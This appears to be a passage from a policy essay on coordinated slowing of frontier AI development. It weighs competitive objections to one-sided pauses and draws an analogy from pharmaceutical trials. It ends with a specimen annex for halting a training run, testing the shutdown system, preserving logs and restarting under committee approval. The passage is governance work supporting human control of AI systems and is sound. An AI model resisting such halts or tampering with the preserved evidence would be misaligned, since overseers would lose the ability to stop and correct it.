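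His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing down together through embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. The two essays contradict each other less than they seem to, because the first argues mainly against a one-sided halt and the second tries to avoid one. Evaluators are a sensible first step, since each company needs a way to know that the others have slowed down.

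Others give different answers to the objection:

- A short pause costs a short lead. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September. A developer several months ahead could afford pauses of that length, though perhaps not one that lasted until researchers had solved a hard problem in alignment.
- A rival can choose not to take advantage. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which had the stronger model when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up.
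- Shared rules remove the disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI describes its own pause as competitively costly and wants every developer to meet the same conditions. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* describes its similar call for international standards, which would apply to open models as well as closed ones.

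Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, so it would be safer for a regulator or standards body to write shared rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create such a body by early 2027. Smaller companies suspect that such rules are meant to keep the largest developers ahead. Toner replies that the strictest requirements should apply to the companies building the most advanced systems, which would give others room to catch up.

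Torcetrapib offers a partial comparison. When Pfizer stopped developing it, Roche, Merck and Eli Lilly were working on drugs with the same target. They continued, knowing that torcetrapib had raised blood pressure and that their own drugs must not. Roche and Lilly later stopped large trials for futility. Merck's drug reduced heart problems slightly, but the company decided not to seek approval. Pfizer's halt let its competitors move ahead, but each had to test its own drug under the same regulators, and Pfizer's published results made their trials safer.

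AI developers have no common regulator to make them repeat the test, but they could still publish why they stopped. In October, OpenAI disclosed a flaw that its agents had exposed in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The disclosure helped everyone who runs that software, including OpenAI's rivals.

### A specimen rule for stopping and restarting

The specimen charter gives the developer the final decision. This annex would apply whenever the developer stops a run, whether or not the committee asked for the stop. The numbers in the annex are illustrative.

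**Annex E: carrying out a stop and restarting**

1. Halt. Within one hour of the decision, staff stop the run, save a checkpoint and block all other use of the model. The evaluation group tests the shutdown system before training and every month afterwards.
2. Evidence. Nobody deletes or alters logs, checkpoints or messages from the previous 90 days.
3. Cause. The developer gives the committee a written account of what happened, what it has repaired and what it still does not understand. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report.
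4. Test. Before seeing the repair, the evaluation group writes down the test that the repair must pass and the number of attempts. The group runs the test itself.
5. Checkpoint. Training resumes from the latest checkpoint that predates the fault and passes the tests in Annex A. If the fault has no clear starting date, the developer goes back to the end of pretraining.
6. Approval. The committee recommends a restart only if four of its five members agree. The pause does not expire while they wait for evidence.
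7. Disagreement. A developer that restarts against this advice publishes the fact within two working days, along with its reasons. If a competitor's progress is one of them, it says so.
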